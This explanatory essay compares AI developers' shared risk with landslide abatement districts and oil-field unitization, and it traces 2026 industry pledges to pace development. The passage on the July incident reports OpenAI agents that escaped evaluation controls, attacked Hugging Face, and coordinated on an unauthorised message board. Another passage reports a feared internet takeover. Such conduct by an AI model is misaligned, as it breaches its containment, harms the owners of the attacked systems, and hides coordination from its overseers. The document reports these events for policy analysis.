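# State backstops for shared hazards that private developers fail to manage

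## What a state backstop is

A state backstop is a public power or fund that a government holds in reserve and uses when private parties fail to manage a hazard they share. Governments keep backstops for banks, nuclear plants and chemical works, and people now debate whether the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems need one too. It is easiest to see how a backstop works on a smaller scale, in Rancho Palos Verdes, a coastal city of about 42,000 people in Los Angeles County where whole neighbourhoods stand on moving ground.

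### One hillside, many owners

The city sits on a group of ancient landslides. Road building in the mid-1950s reactivated one of them, Portuguese Bend, which destroyed 140 homes, according to ABC News' *Residents of landslide-stricken city in California offered $42M in buyout program*. The neighboring Abalone Cove slide began to move in 1978. Geologists think that in both slides, groundwater lets the upper ground slip towards the sea along sloping beds of altered volcanic ash.

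No single homeowner could stop the landslide. An owner can drain her own lot, but rain that falls on the neighbours' lots and on the canyons above still soaks down to the same slip surface, and her lot moves with the rest. The remedies geologists proposed in the City of Rancho Palos Verdes' *Request for a State of Emergency for the Greater Portuguese Bend Landslide* (2024) all cross property lines: filling the fissures, lining the canyons, piping surface water to the ocean, and pumping groundwater out from below. If paying for this work is voluntary, each owner is better off letting the others pay.

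California's legislature responded with the Beverly Act of 1979, which created the geologic hazard abatement district, a body through which property owners can tax themselves and one another. *Geologic Hazard Abatement Districts* (Olshansky, 1986) describes the procedure. Owners of at least 10% of the land sign a petition, or the local council passes a resolution. A certified engineering geologist writes a "plan of control" that describes the hazard and the proposed works. The council holds hearings and must drop the proposal if owners of more than half the district's assessed value object. Otherwise it may form the district, which becomes an independent body with an elected board and can levy assessments, issue bonds and take land by compulsory purchase. Each assessment becomes a lien on the property (Public.Law, *Public Resources Code section 26654*), so owners who hold nearly half the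 value may have to pay for works they opposed.

The legislature wrote the act with Abalone Cove in mind. According to *Geologic Hazard Abatement Districts*, it let homeowners there treat the slide as a single physical thing regardless of boundaries, and a companion bill shielded such districts from liability for work on gradual earth movements. The owners formed the first district in January 1981. It still runs pumping wells, which it says can halt or slow the slide "except during periods of exceptional rainfall" (Abalone Cove Landslide Abatement District, 2022). Owners elsewhere balked at the cost. Homeowners at Mount Washington in Los Angeles gave up on a district because they felt they could not afford the works. The Real Deal reported in *Anaheim Hills homeowners vote on tax to pay for landslide pumps* (2023) that homeowners in a special district in Anaheim Hills twice voted against a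 tax to keep their groundwater pumps running.

Exceptional rain fell on Rancho Palos Verdes in the winters of 2023 and 2024. By April 2024 the Abalone Cove slide was moving 95 times as fast as in November 2019, according to the city's published measurements. By then a second district, at Klondike Canyon, had asked the city for a $1.9 million loan. The board of the Klondike Canyon Geological Hazard Abatement District (2026) later declared that the danger was probably more than its own staff and equipment could control.

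The city acted first, followed by the state and federal governments. The city council declared a local emergency on 3 October 2023 and halted most building in the slide area. On 20 February 2024 it asked Governor Gavin Newsom to proclaim a state emergency, which he did on 3 September. Between August and October the city drilled deep new wells, and in some places the ground's movement slowed by as much as 80% within a month. In late October, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) offered $42 million to buy out the worst-hit owners. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Feds to spend $42 million buying landslide-damaged homes in Rancho Palos Verdes* (2024) that this would cover buyouts for about 20 of the roughly 200 affected homes.

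### Four questions

Anyone designing a backstop has to decide what triggers it, what the state may then do, who pays, and how it ends. Rancho Palos Verdes addressed all four questions, though some of its answers were poor.

To proclaim a state of emergency under California law, the governor must find "conditions of extreme peril" that no single local government can control. The State of California's *Proclamation of a State of Emergency* (2024) bases that finding on the loss of basic utilities. On 29 August the moving ground damaged a power line and started a brush fire, and by 2 September Southern California Edison had cut off power to 245 homes, most of them indefinitely. Governor Newsom issued the proclamation the next day. The slide had long been getting worse. The land was moving 10 feet a year when the city made its request in February, and 9 to 12 inches a week by September, or roughly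 39 to 52 feet a year. Federal buyout money from FEMA becomes available when the president declares a disaster, and the City of Rancho Palos Verdes' *Voluntary Property Buyout Program* traces this grant to a declaration for the storms of 31 January to 9 February 2024. Without those storms, the same homes could have slid just as far without that particular fund becoming available.

Newsom's proclamation ordered so little that an earlier one might not have changed much. He told state agencies to lend staff and equipment, told residents to obey emergency officials, and offered aid to local governments. The city had most wanted permission to skip the state's environmental review and permits from the coastal commission, the water boards and other agencies, so that it could drill and drain at once. The proclamation contains a finding that strict compliance with various statutes would delay the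 work, but neither of its two orders suspends any of them. Two years later the council was still looking for a way around the environmental review. *RPV Landslide Updates* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the council voted to continue forming a third abatement district, for Portuguese Bend itself, at a start-up cost of about $500,000, partly because a district's works are exempt from the review.

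Owners pay their districts' assessments. The city has committed $64.4 million since October 2022, according to Eos' *Movement at the Portuguese Bend landslide complex* (2026). That is about $1,500 for every resident, and most residents do not live on the slide. In a buyout, FEMA covers 75% of the home's value on 1 December 2022, before the land sped up, and the seller absorbs the other 25%. FEMA made the formal award only in October 2026, two years after the announcement. It awarded more than $54 million for 27 homes, or about $2 million each, according to Random Lengths News' *City of Rancho Palos Verdes Awarded Over $54 Million in FEMA Grants* (2026). Owners had sent in 85 applications. Public money can also be withdrawn after it is promised. CBS News' *Rancho Palos Verdes receives over $50 million in federal grants for landslide* reports that the city won $23 million for stabilisation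 works in 2023 under a FEMA programme that the Trump administration then moved to terminate. A later grant of $37 million was meant to help make up the loss.

Newsom's proclamation has no end date. The city must regularly renew its own emergency declaration, and in September 2026, nearly three years after the first one, the council was considering another 60 days. Edison would consider restoring power to Portuguese Bend once ground movement near its equipment fell below an inch a week and stayed there, according to Random Lengths News' *RPV City Council to Receive Latest Landslide Update Sept. 15 as Movement* (2026). The average across the moving area dropped to 0.99 inches a week in August 2026. By early November it was back up to 1.01, according to the survey in Random Lengths News' *RPV City Council Reviews Landslide Emergency Updates and Hydrology Study Findings* (2026). The city will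 demolish the 27 homes, and the deeds will keep the land open permanently.

### What a backstop is not

A backstop takes effect only when something triggers it, whereas ordinary regulation applies all the time. The permits that the city wanted to skip, for example, bind every builder on that coast every year, whether or not the ground moves. Once triggered, a backstop may loosen ordinary rules as well as add new ones.

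Liability alone means private suits after harm, and homeowners at Abalone Cove tried that too. In 1979, a group of 47 sued the county and the city over the slide. They waited eight years for a settlement, and in that time the slide damaged nearly 50 homes, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Landslide Settlement Calls for Homeowners to Share $5 Million*. The Los Angeles Times (1990) later reported that homeowners who had taken no part in the suit were protesting liens under the settlement. A lawsuit can transfer money and deter carelessness, but it doesn't pump out water while the case is pending.

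A state backstop protects the public from a hazard, and it may let the responsible firm fail or order it to stop operating. In a bailout, the state lends or gives a failing company money to keep trading, which benefits its shareholders and creditors first. The distinction is less clear in Rancho Palos Verdes because the owners of the hazardous land are also the hazard's victims, so a payment to protect the public is a payment to the owners. Still, the buyout costs them a quarter of the price and takes the land out of use, whereas few bailouts impose similar terms on a bank.

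In late 2025 the press also used "backstop" to mean a possible government guarantee of the loans that pay for AI data centres. Such a guarantee protects lenders if a borrower defaults, which can happen even when every AI system is working safely. It does nothing about a dangerous system whose owner repays its loans, and if anything it makes building cheaper.

There are three kinds of backstop proper. Triggers and orders are laws that allow or require an official to restrict a private activity once a stated condition is met. Compelled collective action makes owners join, fund or obey a common scheme even if they object, as an abatement district does. Public money pays for clean-up and repair, or for losses too large for private insurers and the industry to cover. Rancho Palos Verdes has needed all three at once, which suggests that they are better treated as complements than as alternatives.

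### When the owners are AI companies

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts while training the model on text and other data. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier developer is a firm that trains such models. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

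These definitions are loose, and it is hard to make them precise in law. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for AI, gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind one of the best reasoning systems of the day. The edge of a landslide will be roughly where a geologist mapped it a year earlier, but the frontier of AI moves, so Winter and Bullock would have an agency define it and keep updating the definition.

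A trigger that depends on facts inside a company is of little use unless the company has some duty to report them. In Rancho Palos Verdes, surveyors measure the slides and the city publishes the rates, so anybody can see whether the ground is moving faster or slower than an inch a week. With a new AI model, the developer is the first to know, and may be the only one to know, what the model can do and how well its weights are guarded. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required companies building the most advanced systems to report their internal safety tests and their protection of weights to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimated the burden at about five companies each sending an email every few months. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

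Rivalry makes joint safety work harder for AI developers than for the homeowners at Abalone Cove. Those homeowners gained when a neighbour's lot stopped moving, and they had no customers to lose by paying for a well. A developer that slows down for safety may fall behind one that does not, and working on a common danger may require it to show a competitor some of what makes its product valuable. Competition law can also hinder cooperation, and Winter and Bullock suggest a safe harbour for defined kinds of safety information. Some homeowners would not pay even to protect their own houses, and developers may have less reason to pay because much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who own no part of it.

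An order to delay a model's release works only while nobody but the developer has the weights. If a foreign government or a criminal group has stolen them, the order restrains the developer, which was willing to obey it, but not the thieves.

Winter and Bullock propose building the reserve now and holding off on most of the rules. The reserve would consist of reporting duties, government testing, expert staff, and conditional rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. They leave out wider emergency powers because they fear what a government might do with them. Their case rests heavily on timing. They argue that such institutions take years to build, and that a government that starts only once the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Abalone Cove had its district within three years of the first cracks, but the landslide there moved slowly enough to allow that.

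## Why owners of a shared hazard fail to act together

Homeowners at Abalone Cove agreed to tax themselves for pumps, while those at Mount Washington considered the same kind of scheme and gave up. Collective failure occurs when every owner would gain from joint action but the owners don't act together, or do so too late. It has at least four causes, which call for different remedies: free-riding, hold-outs, private information and weak links. One invented example can show all four.

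### Four firms and a delay

Suppose four firms are each about to release a new AI model. Any of them can delay its release to do more safety work, at a cost of 3. Each firm that does not delay adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost every firm 40 and the public 400. (The unit could be a hundred million dollars. Only the proportions matter.)

Delaying reduces a firm's own expected loss by 2 (5% of 40) but costs it 3, so each firm releases on time, whatever it expects the others to do. When all four do so, the chance of disaster is 20% and each firm expects to lose 8, compared with 3 if all four had delayed.

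An unenforced promise to delay would fail, because once the other three firms have delayed, the fourth loses 2 by releasing and 3 by keeping its word. Economists call this free-riding, because the firm benefits from the others' delay without delaying itself. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that a large group will not usually pursue its common interest unless something compels its members or rewards them separately. The homeowners at Abalone Cove were also tempted to free-ride over their pumps. In the example, an expected penalty of more than 1 for releasing would be enough to make each firm delay.

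The example so far has left out the public. Each delay spares the public an expected loss of 20 and the four firms together a loss of 8, so it is worth 28 and costs 3. If a delay cost less than 2, every firm would delay without prompting. Between 2 and 8, all four would gain from a binding agreement to delay, and not reaching one would be a collective failure. Between 8 and 28, the firms would all prefer to release, although the public would be much better off if they waited. Even an industry pact that every member kept would not help in that range, because no firm would want it to require a delay.

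Suppose delay again costs each firm 3, and the firms can sign binding contracts. Three of them agree to delay. Each expects to lose 5, which is 3 from delaying and 2 from the risk that the fourth firm still creates. The fourth firm expects to lose only 2. Signing would cost it 1 and save the other three a total of 6, so it can become a hold-out, refusing to sign until they pay it most of that 6. Any of the four could do this, and each would like to be the last to sign.

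Private information can prevent a deal even if nobody is greedy about the split. Suppose the other firms cannot tell whether delay costs the fourth firm 3 or 7. The fourth firm needs a payment of 1 if its cost is 3 and 5 if its cost is 7, and the others would gain from buying the delay at either price. But a firm with a cost of 3 has an incentive to claim 7. If the others suspect this and offer only 1, a firm with a cost of 7 will refuse, and all four lose a deal that would have benefited them.

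In the cases so far, the risks add up, so each firm's delay helps a little. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different kind of hazard, using an imaginary island where each resident builds the sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the rest is. Theft of model weights can work like this. If four firms hold models with the same dangerous ability, a thief needs to steal only the worst-guarded copy.

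The example becomes a weakest-link hazard if the chance of disaster is 20% when even one firm fails to delay and zero when all four delay. A firm that trusts the other three to delay now saves 8 by delaying, which is more than the cost of 3, so it delays. A firm that expects at least one of them to release saves nothing by delaying, so it releases too. Universal delay and universal release are therefore both stable. If a firm treats the others' choices as independent, it needs to be about 72% sure that each of the other three will delay before it does so itself. With ten firms, it would need to be about 90% sure of each of the other nine. These firms need reassurance, and an inspector they all believed might be enough to provide it. In the free-riding version, no firm would delay even with an inspector.

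### What happened in the oil fields

Oil fields are a good test of this theory because the owners knew they were wasting money and the records cover decades. In the United States, an oil reservoir often lies beneath land with many owners, and the "rule of capture" gives the oil to whoever brings it to the surface. Each firm therefore drills fast, before its neighbours can drain the oil. In Kilgore, Texas, a one-acre lot had 27 producing wells. Such rapid drilling releases the underground pressure that pushes oil up the wells, and much of the oil then stays in the rock for good.

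Engineers have long known that the remedy is unitization, in which the lease owners put one operator in charge of the whole field and divide the net revenue by agreed shares. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, cite trade-press estimates from the 1940s that early unitization would let some gas-driven fields yield two to five times as much oil as unrestrained drilling.

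Owners seldom unitized their oil pools. The economist Joe Bain, quoted in *Open-Access Losses and Delay in the Assignment of Property Rights* (Libecap 2007), wrote in 1947 that of some 3,000 American pools, no more than a dozen were fully unitized and only 185 had even partial units. Even successful talks were slow. *Oil field unitization* (Wiggins and Libecap 1985) followed seven units in Texas and New Mexico, where owners took four to nine years to agree. In five of the seven, the final unit covered less land than the early talks had. All seven cases ended in some kind of deal, so the sample probably makes private bargaining look more successful than it was.

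For the companion study, Libecap and Wiggins matched lists of units with the output of every field in three states from 1948 to 1975. They counted only units that covered a whole field.

| State | Rule for forming a unit | Share of output from whole-field units, 1948 | 1960 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Every owner must agree | 0% | 7% | 20% |
| Oklahoma | A majority can bind the rest (85% from 1945, 63% from 1951) | 9% | 24% | 38% |
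| Wyoming | Mostly federal land, where firms usually form units before drilling | 58% | 64% | 82% |

Texas comes closest here to a test of purely voluntary agreement, and after a quarter of a century four-fifths of its oil still came from fields without a complete unit. After allowing for field size and depletion, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that federal policy in 1975 added about 59 percentage points to Wyoming's share of oil from fields with complete units, compared with Texas, and that Oklahoma's law added about 14 to Oklahoma's share. In a random sample of 261 fields from Oklahoma's files, 134 had less than unanimous approval for the unit. Under the Texas rule, any one of those dissenters could have kept the unit from covering the whole field.

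The Texas figures overstate private failure. State antitrust law made unitization effectively illegal until 1949, so the zero for 1948 doesn't show whether owners were willing to cooperate. The table also leaves out the partial units that many Texas owners formed, and by 1971 the 15 largest of these produced 26% of the state's oil. Weaver (1986), a book on Texas unitization, aims to explain how the state achieved a substantial amount of it without a compulsory law. But partial units are a poor substitute for unitizing a whole field. Owners of the Slaughter field in west Texas formed 28 of them and drilled 427 injection wells, at about $360,000 each, just to stop oil from crossing the boundaries between units.

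Texas regulators also caused some of the obstruction. They exempted small leases from the limits on drilling, and on the huge East Texas field they set production quotas per well, so an owner who packed wells onto a small plot could legally drain oil from neighbouring land. Owners who joined a unit gave up that advantage. The small producers who refused to join also lobbied against laws that would have forced them to, and defeated those laws in Texas.

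### Why lease values blocked the deals

The owners mostly agreed that unitization would make the field more valuable, but they fought over their shares. A unit agreement normally fixes each lease's share permanently, because after the operator closes some wells and uses others for injection, nobody can work out which lease a barrel came from. An owner who accepts too small a share is stuck with it for the life of the field, often 20 years or more.

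Each firm learned about the reservoir by drilling its own lease, but a well shows only the rock close by, so engineers had to guess at the rest. In talks over the Prentice field in west Texas, their estimates of the rock's porosity (how much space it has for oil) differed by 60 to 100%. Libecap and Wiggins say that such differences helped delay agreement there by nine years. Firms also held production records that others could not verify. A firm whose private data looked better than the public estimate had reason to stay out and wait for a larger share, while a firm with disappointing data was keen to join. Side payments could not solve this problem, since every firm had an incentive to claim that its data looked good.

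The worst hold-outs tended to be small firms with one rich lease, because the damage from delay fell mostly on others. A firm with leases all over the field would bear much of that damage itself, since any delay would hurt some of its leases.

Agreement was easiest at the start and end of a field's life. Before anyone drilled, all the leases looked alike and firms could share by acreage. Near the end, everyone knew what each lease was worth, but much of the waste had already happened. Federal lands offer a test of this explanation. Firms there usually formed units smoothly at the exploration stage, but on older federal fields, which they had developed before forming a unit, talks dragged on or collapsed as they did in Texas. The same federal leasing law applied in both cases, so the timing of the talks explains a difference that the law does not. Salt Creek, the largest field in Wyoming,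 went 22 years from discovery to unitization.

AI developers negotiating a joint delay would face a similar problem, since each knows far more about its own next model than its rivals do. The firm about to pull ahead would lose the most from a pause, but it cannot prove this without showing the others its work, and a firm with little to release can claim the same loss. If the pattern seen in oil holds, the firm with the most promising unreleased model will be the hardest to sign up, and the best time for a deal is before anyone knows which firm that will be.

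The comparison isn't exact. AI developers could adjust the terms of an agreement as new test results came in, which oil owners could rarely do with their shares. But oil owners could all measure the falling pressure in their wells, while AI developers disagree about how large the danger is. Large oil firms also had a reason to cooperate because they owned pieces of the whole field, and few AI developers have a similar reason. The nearest equivalent to those firms may be an investor with stakes in several developers.

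### When owners do manage a shared resource

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes cases in which people successfully managed a shared resource. Swiss villagers kept their alpine pasture in good order for centuries by a rule that nobody could send more cows up in summer than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check compliance by counting the cows. Irrigators in Spain and elsewhere had equally durable arrangements for sharing water. These cases are evidence against the assumption that owners of a shared hazard must fail to act together.

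Ostrom also asked what the successful groups had in common. Libecap lists eight conditions from her 1998 article, and the table applies each one to a handful of rival AI firms.

| Ostrom's condition | A handful of rival AI firms |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Weak. New firms can enter, and weights can be published or stolen. |
| Benefits roughly in proportion to costs, and rules that fit local conditions | Doubtful. A common delay costs the leading firm most, and the safety it buys goes to everyone. |
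| Affected people can take part | Half met. The firms can, but the public has no seat, and in the four-firm example it bears 20 of every 28 units of expected harm. |
| Monitors answer to the users | Possible, but the monitor would have to see trade secrets. |
| Graduated sanctions | Weak. Firms could fine or expel a member for small breaches, but one large breach could be the disaster itself. |
| Cheap local forums for settling disputes | Achievable. A few firms could set one up quickly. |
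| Government does not challenge the right to organise | Uncertain, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. |
| Smaller bodies nested within larger ones | Partly achievable within one country, and much harder across rival countries. |

The frontier developers' biggest advantage in trying to act together is that there are so few of them. Libecap (2025), in *State Regulation of Open-Access, Common-Pool Resources*, says that informal solutions are feasible where the group is small, its members have similar costs and aims, and the resource isn't worth much. The developers meet the first condition, but the resource they share is far too valuable to meet the last. Whether their costs and aims are similar enough probably depends on how close the race is.

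Prudhoe Bay, the giant Alaskan oil field discovered in 1968, had few owners, but they still struggled to agree on a plan. The field held both oil and gas. An oil owner would pump the gas back down to push out more oil, while a gas owner would sell it. Talks took more than eight years and produced two competing areas on one reservoir, one for oil, led by BP, and one for gas, led by ARCO. The companies amended the agreement at least seven times in the 1980s and 1990s, and according to Libecap the field became one unit in practice only when BP bought ARCO, 31 years after the discovery. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, trace the difficulty to the presence of two different substances in one field. Two AI developers might have the same trouble finding a common plan if one sells access to its model and the other gives the weights away.

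Ostrom's villagers also had time to learn. If they put too many cows on the mountain, they saw the grass thin and sent fewer the next year. A group can reach a good rule by trial and error when it can see its errors and recover from them. For some of the dangers that people fear from frontier AI, the first serious error may be too large to learn from. This seems to me a bigger difference between the Swiss pasture and the AI industry than any single one in the table.

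### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much it helps to have few competitors in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

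When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little.

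With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

Going from two teams to four raises the risk in every column. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If enmity falls to 0.5, four teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions, and the risk drops from 50% to zero.

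Surprisingly, knowledge generally makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will take safety risks to catch up. When every team knows where the others stand, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. But if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take safety risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. When both skill and enmity matter little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

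This is consistent with the oil evidence, where secret information blocked agreement, because the oil owners were bargaining and the teams in the model never do. Both findings favour an early deal, made while nobody knows who is ahead. The model deals with information about capability, so it gives firms no reason to hide what they know about hazards or safeguards from one another, still less from a regulator. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *ai race* warns that believing ignorance is safer could itself encourage secrecy and make it harder to build trust between teams.

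Armstrong and colleagues present their model as simple and list refinements it lacks, such as uncertain information and levels of enmity that vary between teams. The model may also be wrong to treat safety purely as a handicap. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. The model also makes the strong assumption that only the first AI matters. Several companies now sell frontier models side by side, and a firm that expects to compete again next year has a reputation to protect. Finally, the model includes no contracts or regulator. Its percentages describe a race in which the teams never reach an agreement, and they don't show how likely an agreement is.

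## Whether AI developers have failed to manage their shared risk

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that they faced a common danger, and two of the companies slowed some of their work because of it. Showing that the industry nonetheless failed collectively would require evidence that the companies knew about the risk and had ways to reduce it, that all of them would have gained if everyone had adopted those measures, and that they still did not act together adequately in the time they had. Evidence that one company ignored a warning about its own operations might show negligence, but it would not show that the industry can't cooperate.

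### February to August: a withdrawn pledge and an attack

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, promised in 2023 to stop training or releasing models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem", arguing that if it paused while others pressed on with weak protections, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It kept its existing safeguards but moved stronger ones, such as security that could keep a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, to a list of industry-wide recommendations that it will not commit to following alone. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic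 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people had thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote had always let Anthropic relax its safeguards, at first only in an "extreme emergency" and later whenever a rival was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protection. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model while it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak protections, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety.

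OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, several models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform developers use to share models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the incident independently. It found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

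Late that month, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi. The letter asked the government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, by Fist and Khan, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development."

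### September to November: calls for restraint, and new models

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking the industry to slow down. One reason he gave was that since the summer AI had been helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and progress had become drastically faster. He also feared that a more capable swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He saw the attack as a shared problem because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

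Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

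On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary joint commitment that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security.

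Developers kept releasing new models. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released two on 9 November, ten days before it listed on the stock market.

Anthropic and OpenAI both returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed federal legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, from November to January. It planned to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident had prompted the delay,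 and Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January. Anthropic was also testing a rule barring anyone there from using a new frontier model to make later models more capable until 14 days after the new model's training ends. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

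OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, asked for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards," and said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

### Knowledge, means and joint gain

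The companies knew of the risk. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had written by early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A sceptic can reply that alarming statements are good publicity. The blog Tech Trenches lines up Anthropic's warnings with its product launches and financing, though it concedes that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. But some of the evidence came from outside the companies. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

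It is less clear whether the companies had the means to act together. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested in 2023 that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of capability at the frontier. But a cap needs a way to check compliance, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The article adds that the test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. The employees who signed the July letter asked for help developing the tools for pacing, so they presumably did not think the tools were ready.

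Some joint measures need no new science. Developers could all agree to wait a set period before using a new model to build the next one, and evaluators with full access could check the logs. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, hoping that rivals will adopt it as a common metric. Developers may be justified in not setting a precise cap because progress is hard to measure precisely, but that difficulty doesn't excuse their failure to reach any agreement.

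Joint gain is the hardest point to establish. As in the four-firm example, a company may want a binding agreement to delay, or it may lose so much from delay that it would rather release even if the others waited. Its public promises may not show which. By June, Anthropic had promised to slow down if every rival did too, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." A company that wanted a joint slowdown would make that offer, and so might one that didn't want a slowdown but was sure a rival would refuse.

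Nobody will know which companies are of which kind until someone proposes a specific agreement. As Tech Trenches observes, OpenAI's November statement contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Google's model releases don't settle the question either, because Google broke no promise by making them and may have judged the models safe. Anthropic was also releasing models in the same weeks while postponing a training run, so the contrast between the two companies is smaller than it first looks. The releases do show that Anthropic's restraint placed no limit on anyone else.

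### How much weight the voluntary steps can bear

Much of the argument that AI developers have failed to manage their shared risk comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic's February policy says that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Amodei wrote in September that regulation was the most effective method of pacing because it reaches companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily." *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, attacks this passage, arguing that such rules would burden newcomers more than established companies such as Anthropic. If that is right, an established company's call for regulation is weak evidence that voluntary cooperation has failed, because the company might want the rules anyway. This objection applies less to the February statement, which Anthropic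 used to explain why it was withdrawing a promise. Withdrawing the promise lost Anthropic some trust, although the explanation also gave it a respectable reason to withdraw.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what the companies say they have done. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and Anthropic will decide for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay. In October, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its filing for the stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

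Embedded evaluators should make such claims easier to check, but they have not been given everything Amodei described. Zvi says developers are letting them in without full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years, The American Conservative reports. Oil companies that kept their well data private had the same trouble proving their claims to one another.

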